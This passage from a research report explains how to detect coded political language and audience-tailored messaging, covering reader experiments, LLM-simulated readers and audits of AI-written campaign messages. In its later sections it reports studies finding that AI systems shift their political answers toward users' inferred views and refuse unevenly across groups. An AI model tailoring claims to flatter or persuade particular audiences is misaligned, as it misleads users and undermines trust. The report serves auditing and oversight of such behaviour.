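The paraphrase shows that hostel opponents do not read this promise into everything the candidate writes, so the phrase itself must cause most of the difference. The open promise produces almost no divergence in interpretation, even when the two audiences disagree angrily about it, because both understand what is being promised.

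The divergence can be large even when many outsiders understood the meaning. If 100% of insiders and 40% of outsiders reported the promise, the divergence would be about 0.40 bits, slightly higher than before. An evaluator should therefore always report both percentages along with the divergence.

Small samples also inflate the measured divergence. If two audiences of 50 people each interpreted a text identically, and the coders sorted their answers into ten categories, chance alone would produce an average divergence of roughly 0.06 bits. The evaluator can check for this by shuffling the audience labels many times and counting how often the shuffled data give a divergence as large as the real one.

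### Measuring differences in response

The second measure compares the phrase's effect on the two audiences:

contrast = (insiders' rating of the phrase − insiders' rating of the paraphrase) − (outsiders' rating of the phrase − outsiders' rating of the paraphrase).

In Albertson's hymn experiments, the coded line's contrast alone is not good evidence of double-coding, because the openly religious line has a similar one. For first impressions, the contrast is 0.47 − (−0.05), or 0.52, for the coded line and 0.26 − (−0.22), or 0.48, for the open line. On vote intention, the open line has the larger contrast, 0.47 against 0.38.

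The contrast between insiders' and outsiders' reactions cannot by itself distinguish a hidden appeal from an openly divisive one. The coded line's contrast came mostly from insiders who liked it, whereas nearly half of the open line's contrast came from outsiders who were annoyed by it. An evaluator therefore has to examine outsiders' reactions separately.

Albertson's two samples also came from separate studies, so other differences between the studies may have contributed to the contrasts. An evaluator should recruit both audiences at the same time and ask them identical questions.

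### Showing that outsiders missed the meaning

An equivalence test can support the claim that outsiders did not notice a phrase, because it requires evidence that any effect on them was negligible. The evaluator chooses in advance the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie inside the chosen margin. The usual argument, that the phrase had no statistically significant effect on outsiders, is weak because a study can also get that result by having too few participants.

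Suppose, for illustration, that about 210 members of Albertson's general sample saw each version and that the ratings had a standard deviation of 1. The interval for the coded line's effect on first impressions would then run from about −0.21 to +0.11, which would narrowly fail the equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 points either way. The interval for vote intention would run from about −0.30 to +0.02 and fail more clearly. The data would fit both outsiders missing the hymn entirely and a modest number of them noticing and disliking it.

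An equivalence test on attitudes could succeed even if outsiders noticed the second meaning, because they might not care about it. The evaluator can check more directly whether they noticed by using the open answers. This involves setting a ceiling on the share of outsiders who may report the second meaning, then testing whether the true share is below it. One reasonable ceiling is the break-even point, above which the phrase would lose the sender more support than it gained. In the earlier example, that was 8.8%.

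If 18 of 350 outsiders (5%) report the second meaning, the true share is probably no higher than about 7.5%, which is below the ceiling. If only 2 of 40 do, the reported share is still 5%, but the true share could plausibly be as high as 14%.

### How many readers the test needs

The contrast combines four averages, and the noise in each of them adds up. For an 80% chance of detecting a true contrast of size *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, each cell (one audience reading one version) needs about

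*n* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

readers, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings. With *σ* = 1 and *δ* = 0.3, this comes to about 350 readers in each of four cells, or 1,400 in total. Detecting an effect of the same size in a single audience would take only about 350 people altogether.

| Goal, with a standard deviation of 1 | Readers per cell |
|---|---|
| Detect a contrast of 0.5 | About 125 |
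| Detect a contrast of 0.3 | About 350 |
| Show that outsiders' ratings differ by less than 0.2 | About 430 |
| Show that outsiders' ratings differ by less than 0.1 | About 1,700 |
| Tell a contrast of 0.52 from one of 0.48 | About 19,600 |

The last row shows how hopeless it would be to separate Albertson's coded and open lines by comparing their contrasts.

The evaluator can't recruit 700 insiders for the leaflet test, because only a few hundred people fought the hostel. But measuring interpretation takes far fewer people. If 70% of insiders report a meaning in the original and only 10% find it in the paraphrase, a few dozen insiders are enough. The evaluator can spend most of the budget on outsiders, because it is harder to show that few of them see that meaning. The result would show that the two audiences understood the phrase differently, but not how many votes it changed.

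### Whether LLMs can stand in for readers

Recruiting hundreds of people for every suspicious sentence is slow and expensive. An evaluator could instead simulate a thousand readers by telling an LLM to answer as each one, such as a retired teacher or a hostel opponent.

There is good evidence that simulations of this kind can predict average effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, and the model did at least as well as human forecasters. According to Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, a version of this research has since appeared in *Nature*.

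In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o. When people decided alone, the simulations matched the human results in all three experiments, both in the direction of the effect and in whether it was statistically significant. When people decided in groups, the simulations got the direction right in five of six comparisons. The researchers recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people.

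A reader test depends on measuring an interaction, the difference between a phrase's effects on two audiences. Simulations reproduce interactions less well than main effects. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024), simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 published main effects (76%) but only 27% of interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate with people, so some of the original findings may have been wrong.

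The evaluator hopes to find no effect among outsiders, but LLMs standing in for human subjects also often fail to reproduce null results. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three LLMs. Where the original study had found no effect, the models produced a significant one 68% to 83% of the time. They also tended to exaggerate real effects, and did worse on studies of race, gender and ethics, which are common subjects of dog whistles. A simulated out-group might therefore appear to respond to a phrase that real outsiders would ignore.

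A model that simulates people's answers realistically may still estimate a message's effect on them poorly. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three language models, all small and now old, to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The models matched people's individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about twice as large as the regressions'. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the effect estimates less accurate in eight of nine cases.

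### Exaggerated and flattened groups

A reader test compares groups, so it is especially vulnerable to a model's mistakes about how groups differ. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the real ones. The models typically exaggerated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. On a question about government responsibility, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while one model's simulated people differed by 74. The more capable models were no better in this respect.

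Other research finds the opposite problem. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a simulated respondent's entire demographic identity changed the model's answers by less than 2% of the answers' error. Racial attributes were the least reliable. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), cited by Zhu and colleagues, also found that models misrepresent social groups even when the prompt describes them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarizes the literature as finding that simulated samples vary too little and "flatten or caricature groups."

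These findings differ partly because the studies used different models, prompts and questions. An evaluator doesn't know which error to expect. Exaggerating the differences between groups would make an ordinary sentence look double-coded, while understating them would hide a real code.

Two approaches seem to help. The first is to ask the model to estimate what percentage of a group would give each answer, instead of having it play each member in turn. In Chen and colleagues' American data, this reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence between simulated and real answers from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. But those figures are for the population as a whole, and the models still exaggerated differences between groups.

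The second approach is to give the model much more information about real individuals. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built more than 1,000 simulations of real Americans from interviews and survey answers. This could be worthwhile for testing hundreds of messages on the same audience. To test a single leaflet, though, an evaluator who has found enough hostel opponents to interview could show it to them directly.

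### Simulated readers who know too much

Models have difficulty imitating outsiders, the readers who don't know what a coded phrase means. A current LLM's training data covers the coded meanings of *Dred Scott*, "wonder-working power" and the number 88, and the model retains this information even when it plays a voter who has never heard of the code.

*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can set aside knowledge that the person they are playing lacks. Five models played people who had never heard of certain obscure products, substances and organizations. For each real item, the researchers invented a similar-looking fake one. They put 96 direct questions to each of two models, and the characters never claimed to know a real item. But across all five models, the characters rated real items with good reputations 0.32 points higher than the fakes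 on a seven-point scale.

Part of the gap may come from the names, since an invented name can sound less appealing. The study also did not test real people who lacked the knowledge, so it is unclear how far the simulated ratings are from theirs. Still, the result suggests that asking a simulated outsider whether it knows the code is an unreliable check, because the outsider can correctly answer no and then respond as if it knew.

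The problem is more visible in role-play. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), models played characters who could not hear or understand something in the scene. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact, so Zhang could subtract lucky guesses. On average, 11 downloadable models used the hidden fact 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain when the character did not know the language, and 72 points more often when the character could not hear. One character said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying," and then mentioned the parking lot too.

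The best commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within 1 point of guessing in these tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed within about 5. But good behavior could depend on details of the prompt. Changing the format of the scene raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points above guessing.

Zhang found that the leak stopped when the model received only what the character could observe. This does not work for famous codes, because outsiders and insiders observe the same words. The model learned the second meaning in training, so the evaluator cannot remove it by changing the prompt.

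*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes using a second model to estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, then letting the simulated person use that fact with that probability. For a coded phrase, the probability is the share of outsiders who know the code, which is one of the things the reader test is supposed to measure.

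Local codes are more promising because a model that has never encountered "Roots First" really does not know what the slogan means. The evaluator can show one copy of the model the leaflet alone, and a fresh copy the leaflet together with news reports about the hostel campaign. If only the second copy finds a promise to block the hostel, the phrase is worth testing on people. This comparison probably overstates what real insiders notice, since most residents do not reread the local news just before they read a leaflet.

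Simulated readers are therefore useful for testing questions, spotting a paraphrase that accidentally keeps the code, and suggesting second meanings to look for. They cannot yet show that real outsiders missed a second meaning.

### What crowd workers' labels can show

Researchers often pay people to label messages instead of recruiting audiences. *Clear Messages, Ambiguous Audiences* (Sharma and Bhatt, 2026) analyzes labels for 5,000 social media posts that 505 members of Congress wrote in 2013 and 2014. Human crowd workers, not a language model, labeled each post's type (such as an attack, a policy statement or news about constituency work), whether it was partisan or neutral, and whether it addressed a national audience or the politician's constituents.

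Sharma and Bhatt measured confidence by the share of coders who chose the most popular label. Average confidence was above 99% for all three questions. Confidence about the audience was 1.79 percentage points lower for posts about constituency work than for attacks, although coders had no special difficulty with the type or tone of constituency posts.

The proposed explanation is sensible. Readers can tell that a post about a ribbon-cutting reports on local work, but they can't tell from the text whether it is meant to inform people in the district or to show a national audience the politician's hard work for the district.

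The data support this only weakly. Only 159 of the 5,000 posts had two or more judgments, and a post with a single judgment gets 100% confidence, so the high averages mostly reflect the lack of a second opinion. A back-calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that coders disagreed about the audience of about 50 posts, nearly a third of those with more than one judgment. That rate doesn't suggest that political messages are easy to classify. Only about seven of the 50 were constituency posts, so the main finding rests on very few cases. Across all posts, coders agreed slightly less about partisan tone than about audience.

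Even with more judgments, this would not have tested whether different audiences read the posts differently, because Sharma and Bhatt did not compare coders from different audiences. They acknowledge that a post's intended audience may interpret it differently. If all the coders are outside that audience, they will all agree on the innocent meaning of a well-made dog whistle.

Coders' backgrounds can change their labels substantially. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The experiments by Al-Kire and colleagues found that Black and white Christians also interpreted complaints of anti-Christian bias differently.

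Researchers usually settle disagreements between coders by majority vote, which can erase the evidence of double-coding. Suppose 15% of possible coders are insiders, and 70% of insiders and 5% of outsiders notice a second meaning. A random coder then has about a 15% chance of noticing it. With three random coders, the chance that at least two notice it is only about 6%, so the final label would be "no second meaning" about 94% of the time. Keeping every individual label, with some information about who gave it, takes little extra work and preserves the difference between insiders and outsiders.

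### When the evaluator does not know whom to recruit

An evaluator must already suspect that the text targets a particular audience to run this kind of test. Someone who finds the leaflet without knowing about the hostel has no reason to recruit the hostel's opponents.

An evaluator can show the text to a broad sample and check the open answers for an unusual interpretation that several people give independently. This works if the in-group is not too small. If 1% of the town opposed the hostel, and 70% of them recognize the phrase and say so, a sample of 500 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least three such people. If only 0.1% opposed it, the chance is below 1%. The evaluator can improve the odds by recruiting from many local groups instead of sampling the whole town evenly.

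Another option is to have an LLM list possible second meanings and the people who might recognize them. The model's excessive knowledge helps here. But it may suggest dozens of audiences, and testing them all makes false positives more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant even if the text has no second meaning. Any promising result needs a second test on new readers from the same group.

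The best people to start with are often those who have already responded to the message. If a bland email about families attracts unusually many replies or donations from a few districts, the evaluator can ask those who replied what they thought it promised. They may mention the hostel, and the evaluator will then know whom to recruit for a proper test. The people who replied are not a fair sample of insiders, since they include only those the message moved.

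If none of these searches finds an audience that reads the text differently, the evaluator can report only that the groups tested understood it the same way. A few hundred people outside the sample might still read it as a promise.

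## Comparing what an AI system writes for different audiences

A reader test can show that two audiences understand the same text differently, but not that a campaign sent them different texts. An evaluator who can use the same AI system as the campaign can generate a version for each audience.

### How to run a paired-audience audit

A paired-audience audit gives an AI system the same task for different readers and compares what it writes.

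1. Fix the task. The prompt might ask for a 100-word email encouraging a yes vote on the tram, and supply the same facts about the line every time.
2. Change only the reader. One version of the prompt says that the email is for homeowners, and another says that it is for tenants.
3. Generate many emails from each version. LLMs choose words partly at random, so a single pair of emails could differ by luck. If 20% of the emails to tenants and 5% of those to homeowners promised a rent freeze, the evaluator would need about 70 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
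4. Compare emails written for different audiences, and also emails written for the same audience, to learn how much they vary anyway.

A prompt can also imply who the reader is. A campaign that orders an email will normally name its audience, but a chatbot talking to a voter can only infer who the voter is from hints. To audit the chatbot, an evaluator can have a scripted user complain about a landlord, to suggest that they rent, before asking about the tram.

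### How much the outputs vary anyway

An evaluator who skips the same-audience comparison in step 4 can easily mistake rewording for tailoring. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models rewrote complaints in the voices of different personas. A system called Jev then scored each version for the remedy it should receive. The table shows the average distance between Jev's scores for two versions, where 0 means identical scores and 1 means no overlap.

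| Versions compared | Average distance |
|---|---|
| The same text, scored twice | 0.021 |
| The same text, with the answer options in reverse order | 0.058 |
| Two paraphrases, same persona | 0.091 |
| Two paraphrases, different personas | 0.092 |

Someone who tested only one paraphrase per persona would have measured 0.092 and might have attributed nearly all of it to the persona. Jev judged texts rather than writing them, but an audit of written messages has the same problem.

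In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating each request for 100 personas. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. As a control, they also had each model answer the same persona 100 times. Twenty of the 25 models gave less similar answers to different personas than to the same one, which is unlikely to be chance. But when the researchers instead compared which organizations, people and places the answers named, only 14 of the 25 models varied more across personas, about what chance would produce. They concluded that the models mostly changed their emphasis and often kept the same core of named entities.

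The control used only one persona and one topic, the health effects of genetically modified food. This makes it a weak baseline for topics like abortion access, where answers may vary more even when the reader stays the same.

### Why "no reader" is not a neutral baseline

Comparing what a model writes for each audience with its response to a prompt that names nobody can mislead, as Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) show in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They gave six models questions from three political questionnaires and changed only what the asker said about their own politics. The next table covers 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most.

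| Who is asking | Answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', by model |
|---|---|
| Nobody stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models seem to adapt much more to Republicans than to Democrats when their answers are compared with those to the prompt that named nobody. This is partly because they had less room to move left. But the models also seem to have answered the unnamed asker as if that person wanted Democratic-leaning answers. When the researchers asked what answer this person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time. When asked to describe the person, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic.

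An evaluator should therefore compare the audiences directly with each other. A prompt without a reader is still worth including, as one more condition.

### Refusals and implied readers

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used 7,500 conversations to test how six AI systems answer users with different implied views. Scripted users revealed their views over several turns of small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two LLMs scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

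| System | Answers that took no position | Lowest and highest average score among user groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers to compare |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

Timoneda excluded refusals from the scores and analyzed them separately. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3% of its answers to everyone else, a difference that an average would hide. Counting refusals as neutral answers would also have made DeepSeek look moderate, although the few answers it gave ranged from nearly total opposition to abortion to strong support for keeping it legal.

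For every system except GPT-5.5, the scores come from a minority of answers, so the exact averages are uncertain. The evidence is clearer that the systems could adapt to the user when nothing discouraged them, since all six moved toward the user's opinion about pineapple on pizza.

These were answers to direct questions, though. A system that refuses to give its own view on abortion may still write a persuasive leaflet about it on request.

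### Climate messages for men and women

*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, January 2026) audited persuasive writing by GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1. The 50-word messages encouraged men or women in four age groups to support either fossil fuels or clean energy.

In the "standalone" setting, the prompts gave only the reader's age and gender and the position to argue for, and they produced 48 messages. In the "context-rich" setting, the prompts also gave one of five US regions and a theme, such as patriotism or the economy, and they produced 1,320 messages. Each model wrote only one message for each combination, so the comparisons depend on averages over many different prompts.

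Islam compared vocabulary with an odds ratio. If a word makes up *a* of the *A* words counted in men's messages and *b* of the *B* words counted in women's, then

odds ratio = [(*a* + 1) / (*A* − *a* + 1)] / [(*b* + 1) / (*B* − *b* + 1)].

A result above 1 means the word is more typical of men's messages, and the added 1s prevent division by zero. In the paper's worked example, "driven" accounts for 25 of 500 adjectives in men's messages and 10 of 600 in women's. The odds ratio is (26 / 476) / (11 / 591), or about 2.93. (The paper prints 2.47, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

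In the standalone messages, words for assertiveness and independence were more common in messages to men, with odds ratios of 4.03 for GPT-4o, 1.44 for Llama and 4.20 for Mistral. Words for home and family were more common in messages to women, with ratios between 0.40 and 0.44. Each model wrote only eight short messages per gender, so a few words could change these ratios a lot.

The standalone ratios for age have a more serious problem. They should compare each age group with the other three combined, so a common type of word cannot be more typical of every group than of the rest. But the ratios for words expressing warmth are above 1 for all four age groups in all three models, and one reaches 12.12. These figures do not fit the paper's formula, so it would be unwise to rely on them.

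For the context-rich messages, Islam also calculated a Persuasion Bias Index, which is the sum of three parts:

- **Agency** is (*H* − *L*) / (*H* + *L*), where *H* and *L* count verbs that suggest high and low control over events.
- **Certainty** is (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*), where *C* counts words like "will" and "must" and *D* counts hedges like "might" and "could."
- **Commands** are the number of imperative verbs multiplied by 0.1.

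| Model | Index, women | Index, men | Certainty, women | Certainty, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.56 | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.3 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Mistral-Large-2.1 | 0.17 | 0.23 | −0.26 | −0.14 |

All three models hedged more when writing to women, and these differences in certainty were statistically significant. The difference in the whole index was significant for GPT-4o and Llama but not for Mistral. But every model also used slightly more commands when writing to women, though only Mistral's difference was significant.

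The paper's abstract suggests that messages to younger people were also more assertive, but the results for the index do not support this.

| Model | 18–24 | 25–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-Large-2.1 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

GPT-4o and Llama were most assertive toward people aged 45 to 64, and Mistral toward people over 65. The clearest age difference was that all three models wrote less formally to 18- to 24-year-olds than to anyone older.

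### What word counts miss

The paper's examples show how the index can go wrong. One message that scores 2.20 mentions "sun, wind, and waves," and another mentions "fishing trips." The highlighting indicates that the software counted "waves" and "trips" as high-control verbs, although both are nouns here. The second message also ends with "Shall we?", and "shall" is on the list of words that express certainty. Most readers would find "Together, we can power our homes" rousing, but the message it comes from has one of the lowest scores because "can" is on the list of hedges.

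Some parts of the index are also based on very little text. Only 70 of Llama's 440 messages contained a verb from the agency list, so Llama's scores depend mostly on a few hedges and commands.

Even a more careful count would not show what a message claims. "The tram will lower your rent" and "The tram will raise your rent" would get the same count, but only the first would help a campaign win tenants' support for the tram. Islam fixed the position in the prompt, so the study could show how the models argued for it but not whether they would change it for a different reader. The study also did not measure whether the differences made the messages more persuasive.

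### How much a text reveals about its audience

A more general approach is to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to guess which audience each message was written for. The evaluator trains it on some of the messages and tests it on the rest. The classifier can use any difference it finds between the messages, not only words chosen in advance.

The classifier's accuracy sets a minimum on how much information a text carries about its audience. With two equally common audiences, guessing blind removes none of the 1 bit of uncertainty about which is which. If the classifier is right with probability *q*, the text carries at least

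1 − H(*q*) bits,

where H(*q*) is the entropy of a guess that is right with probability *q*, calculated as for reader tests. At 80% accuracy, H is 0.72, so the text carries at least 0.28 bits. It may carry more, because a better classifier might find clues that this one missed.

| Accuracy | Minimum information about the audience |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 70% | 0.12 bits |
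| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

In the climate results, GPT-4o's messages to men and women differ by about 0.3 standard deviations on the persuasion index. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a classifier that used only the index would guess the reader's gender correctly about 56% of the time, which corresponds to 0.01 bits. The full messages contain far more information about gender, since some of them open with "Southwest brothers" or "Southwest sisters."

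Such greetings can push accuracy to nearly 100% even if the messages make identical claims, so the evaluator should remove them and test again. Accuracy also depends on how much text the classifier sees. If it classifies 80% of single emails correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five emails to the same person would be correct 94% of the time. Lee and colleagues saw a similar gain when they pooled texts to guess people's politics.

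Low accuracy can also hide a serious difference. Suppose the emails are identical except that one in 20 sent to tenants promises a rent freeze. The best possible classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time, but the promise could change the vote of someone who got it.

The method can sometimes also help find coded language. If a model wrote "put down roots" mainly in emails for the districts with planned hostels, the phrase would stand out even though it isn't on any list of dog whistles. But if everyone received the same leaflet, the classifier would have no difference to find.

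### Which differences matter

Once an audit has found a difference, the evaluator has to decide what kind it is.

| Kind of difference | To homeowners | To tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary or examples | "It stops five minutes from your front door" | "It stops five minutes from your flat" |
| Emphasis | Describes the effect on house prices | Describes the shorter trip to work |
| Incompatible claims | "No household will pay more tax for this" | "A new tax on homeowners will pay for this" |

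Banyas and colleagues found examples of the milder kinds. When asked whether the US-Mexico border is secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave people under 21 simpler answers, with comparisons to things like showing a library card, which seems harmless. Qwen3-Max began some answers with facts about enforcement and others with facts about geography, and the people whose answers began with enforcement were older on average (39 versus 21). This changes the emphasis on a disputed political question, although every fact in both versions may be true.

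A change of emphasis matters if the omitted information would have affected the reader's decision. If the tram will probably raise rents, an email to tenants that mentions only the commute is misleading, even if everything in it is true. The evaluator can test this by showing tenants the homeowners' email and asking whether they would still vote yes.

### Scoring contradictions

Similarity measures are poor at detecting incompatible claims. "The tram will lower rents" and "The tram will raise rents" are about the same subject and differ by only one word, so software will usually rate them as very similar.

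A better tool is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *MoCoRP* (2025), a paper about chatbots that keep a consistent persona, mentions two datasets for this purpose. Dialogue NLI comes from an existing collection of conversations, and DECODE focuses on detecting contradictions. To adapt the approach to an audit, an evaluator could:

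1. Use an LLM to split each message into separate claims and promises, spelling out what "it" and "they" refer to.
2. Pair claims about the same subject from messages to different audiences.
3. Have a model label each pair, then label it again with the claims in reverse order.
4. Have people check every pair that the model calls a contradiction.
5. Do the same for pairs of messages to the same audience. An LLM sometimes contradicts itself at random, so only the additional contradictions between audiences suggest tailoring.

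Even a low error rate produces many errors when there are so many pairs of claims to compare. With two audiences, 70 emails to each and five claims per email, there are 122,500 pairs. If the model wrongly called 1% of them contradictions, people would have to check 1,225 false alarms. Comparing only claims about the same subject reduces the number of pairs, but it could miss a contradiction between a promise about taxes and one about spending.

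Missing context can lead a model to flag compatible statements as contradictory or to miss a real conflict. "Fares will fall" and "Fares will rise" are compatible if the first concerns students and the second concerns everyone else. "House prices will go up" and "rents will stay low" don't contradict each other as worded, but detecting that the two are hard to deliver together requires some background knowledge about housing.

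Some promises conflict as a set even though no two of them conflict. Suppose the council has €10 million to spend, and a candidate promises €4 million each to pensioners, schools and sports clubs. The candidate could keep any two promises for €8 million, but all three would cost €12 million. Comparing claims in pairs will never find this conflict, so the evaluator needs to add up the promises.

No published error rates seem to exist for contradiction scoring on persuasive messages to different audiences. An evaluator would have to measure them by planting known contradictions among the messages and counting how many the procedure finds.

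### What advertising libraries record

Evaluators outside the company often do not know which model or prompt a campaign used, so they cannot run an audit and can only compare the messages the campaign delivered. For online advertisements, the main public source is an advertising library, a searchable archive run by the platform. According to Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), its Ad Library shows each political advertisement with information about its targeting and cost. Advertisers must prove their identity and include a "paid for by" notice.

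Libraries like this helped expose Future Coalition PAC's contradictory advertisements about Kamala Harris. But they omit much of what an evaluator needs, including a campaign's emails, texts and unpaid posts, the prompts behind an advertisement, and the versions the campaign tested and discarded. Open Terms Archive's *Political Advertising After the TTPA* concludes that such voluntary schemes have not given the public a consistent view of digital political influence.

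Inferring an audience from a library is also uncertain. 404 Media's inference from ZIP codes was strong because two opposed messages went to two kinds of places, and it would have been much weaker with a single advertisement. If 20% of the people in a ZIP code are Muslim, an advertisement shown evenly across it reaches four non-Muslims for every Muslim. Even a full breakdown of recipients by age, sex and region would not show which of them rent their homes. No published study appears to test how accurately researchers can infer intended audiences from these libraries.

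### What European law requires

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, requires far more detailed records. It has applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Its main requirements are:

- Each political advertisement must carry a label that names the sponsor and states whether the advertisement was targeted.
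- A public notice must give the amount spent, the source of the money, the dates and, where feasible, the number of views.
- For online advertisements targeted with personal data, the notice must also describe the groups targeted, the kinds of data used, the reasons for choosing those groups and the number of people reached.
- Targeting may use only data collected from the people concerned, with their explicit consent, and may not profile them using sensitive data, such as their religion or political opinions.

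Publishers must keep the notices for seven years. Approved researchers, journalists, election observers, civil society groups and political actors can ask advertising companies for much of this information, and normally get a reply within a month.

If the tram campaign had run its messages as online advertisements under these rules, a journalist could have found both versions and seen which groups each one targeted. The regulation would not have banned running both, because it leaves the content of advertisements to other laws. It requires sponsors to disclose when they use AI to target or deliver an advertisement, but not when they use it to write one.

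The targeting limits do not apply to newsletters that a party sends to its own members and subscribers, as long as the party does not use personal data to choose who receives which message. A party that sent different emails to the homeowners and tenants on its list would therefore lose this exception.

The regulation produces far fewer records than its drafters probably expected, because Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU. Meta stopped on October 6, 2025, objecting mainly to the limits on targeting. Google complained in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably and that important guidance would arrive too late.

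Some political advertisements still run despite the ban. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) describes a few hundred that mentioned German parties before the state election in Saxony-Anhalt, though few came from official campaigns. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found others in Ireland, and Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) documents enforcement failures during Hungary's April election. An advertisement that runs because nobody declared it political is also unlikely to carry the required notice.

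Most of the persuasion has presumably moved to places with no ad library. Who Targets Me points to influencers and to feeds that reward emotional posts. The EU is building a central repository where people will be able to search notices from every publisher. A pilot opened for voluntary use on October 12, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026).

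### Why private chats leave no public record

A platform can archive an advertisement because it exists before anyone sees it, but a chatbot's private replies never enter such an archive. Timoneda points out that differences in how a system treats its users exist only across conversations.

The European rules do not clearly solve this. Their definition of political advertising might be broad enough to cover a campaign's own chatbot, but the duty to publish notices falls on companies that sell advertising services, and a campaign that runs the chatbot itself may not use one. A general-purpose assistant that answers a voter's question fits the regulation even less well.

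Outsiders can collect volunteers' chats or send in scripted users, but the number of conversations limits what they can find. With 50 conversations per audience, they have a 92% chance of seeing a claim at least once if the chatbot makes it to 5% of those users, but only a 39% chance if it makes the claim to 1%. A campaign could also change the chatbot's instructions the day after they collect the conversations.

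### What developers test now

AI developers can run paired-audience audits more easily than anyone else, but their published tests of political bias measure something else. Timoneda describes two of these tests from 2025. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, each in five versions with different political slants, and graded the answers for bias. Anthropic used paired prompts that asked its model for opposing positions and measured whether it treated the two sides evenly.

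Both tests change the request and keep the audience the same. Suppose a model writes equally good emails for and against the tram. It would pass a test of even-handedness, but it might still put a promise of lower rents in every email to a tenant. To detect this, a developer would need to vary both the position and the audience and compare the claims in all the emails.

Developers' written rules have the same gap. Timoneda notes that neither OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, nor Anthropic's November 2025 statement on even-handedness covers how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

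Tests of harmful manipulation assess a model's power to change what people believe or do. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists dangerous capabilities to watch for. These tests matter for persuasion in general, but they don't measure whether a model is consistent across audiences, since it could be extremely persuasive while telling everyone the same thing, or tell each group something different without persuading many people. No developer appears to have published a test that checks whether a model's persuasive messages make incompatible claims to different audiences, or whether they carry a second meaning for some readers.

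Any developer could adapt Timoneda's scripted conversations for the first purpose, but would need to repeat the test for every release because a model's behavior can change between versions. On abortion, for example, Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives.

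## Judging a flagged message: false alarms, intent and combined evidence

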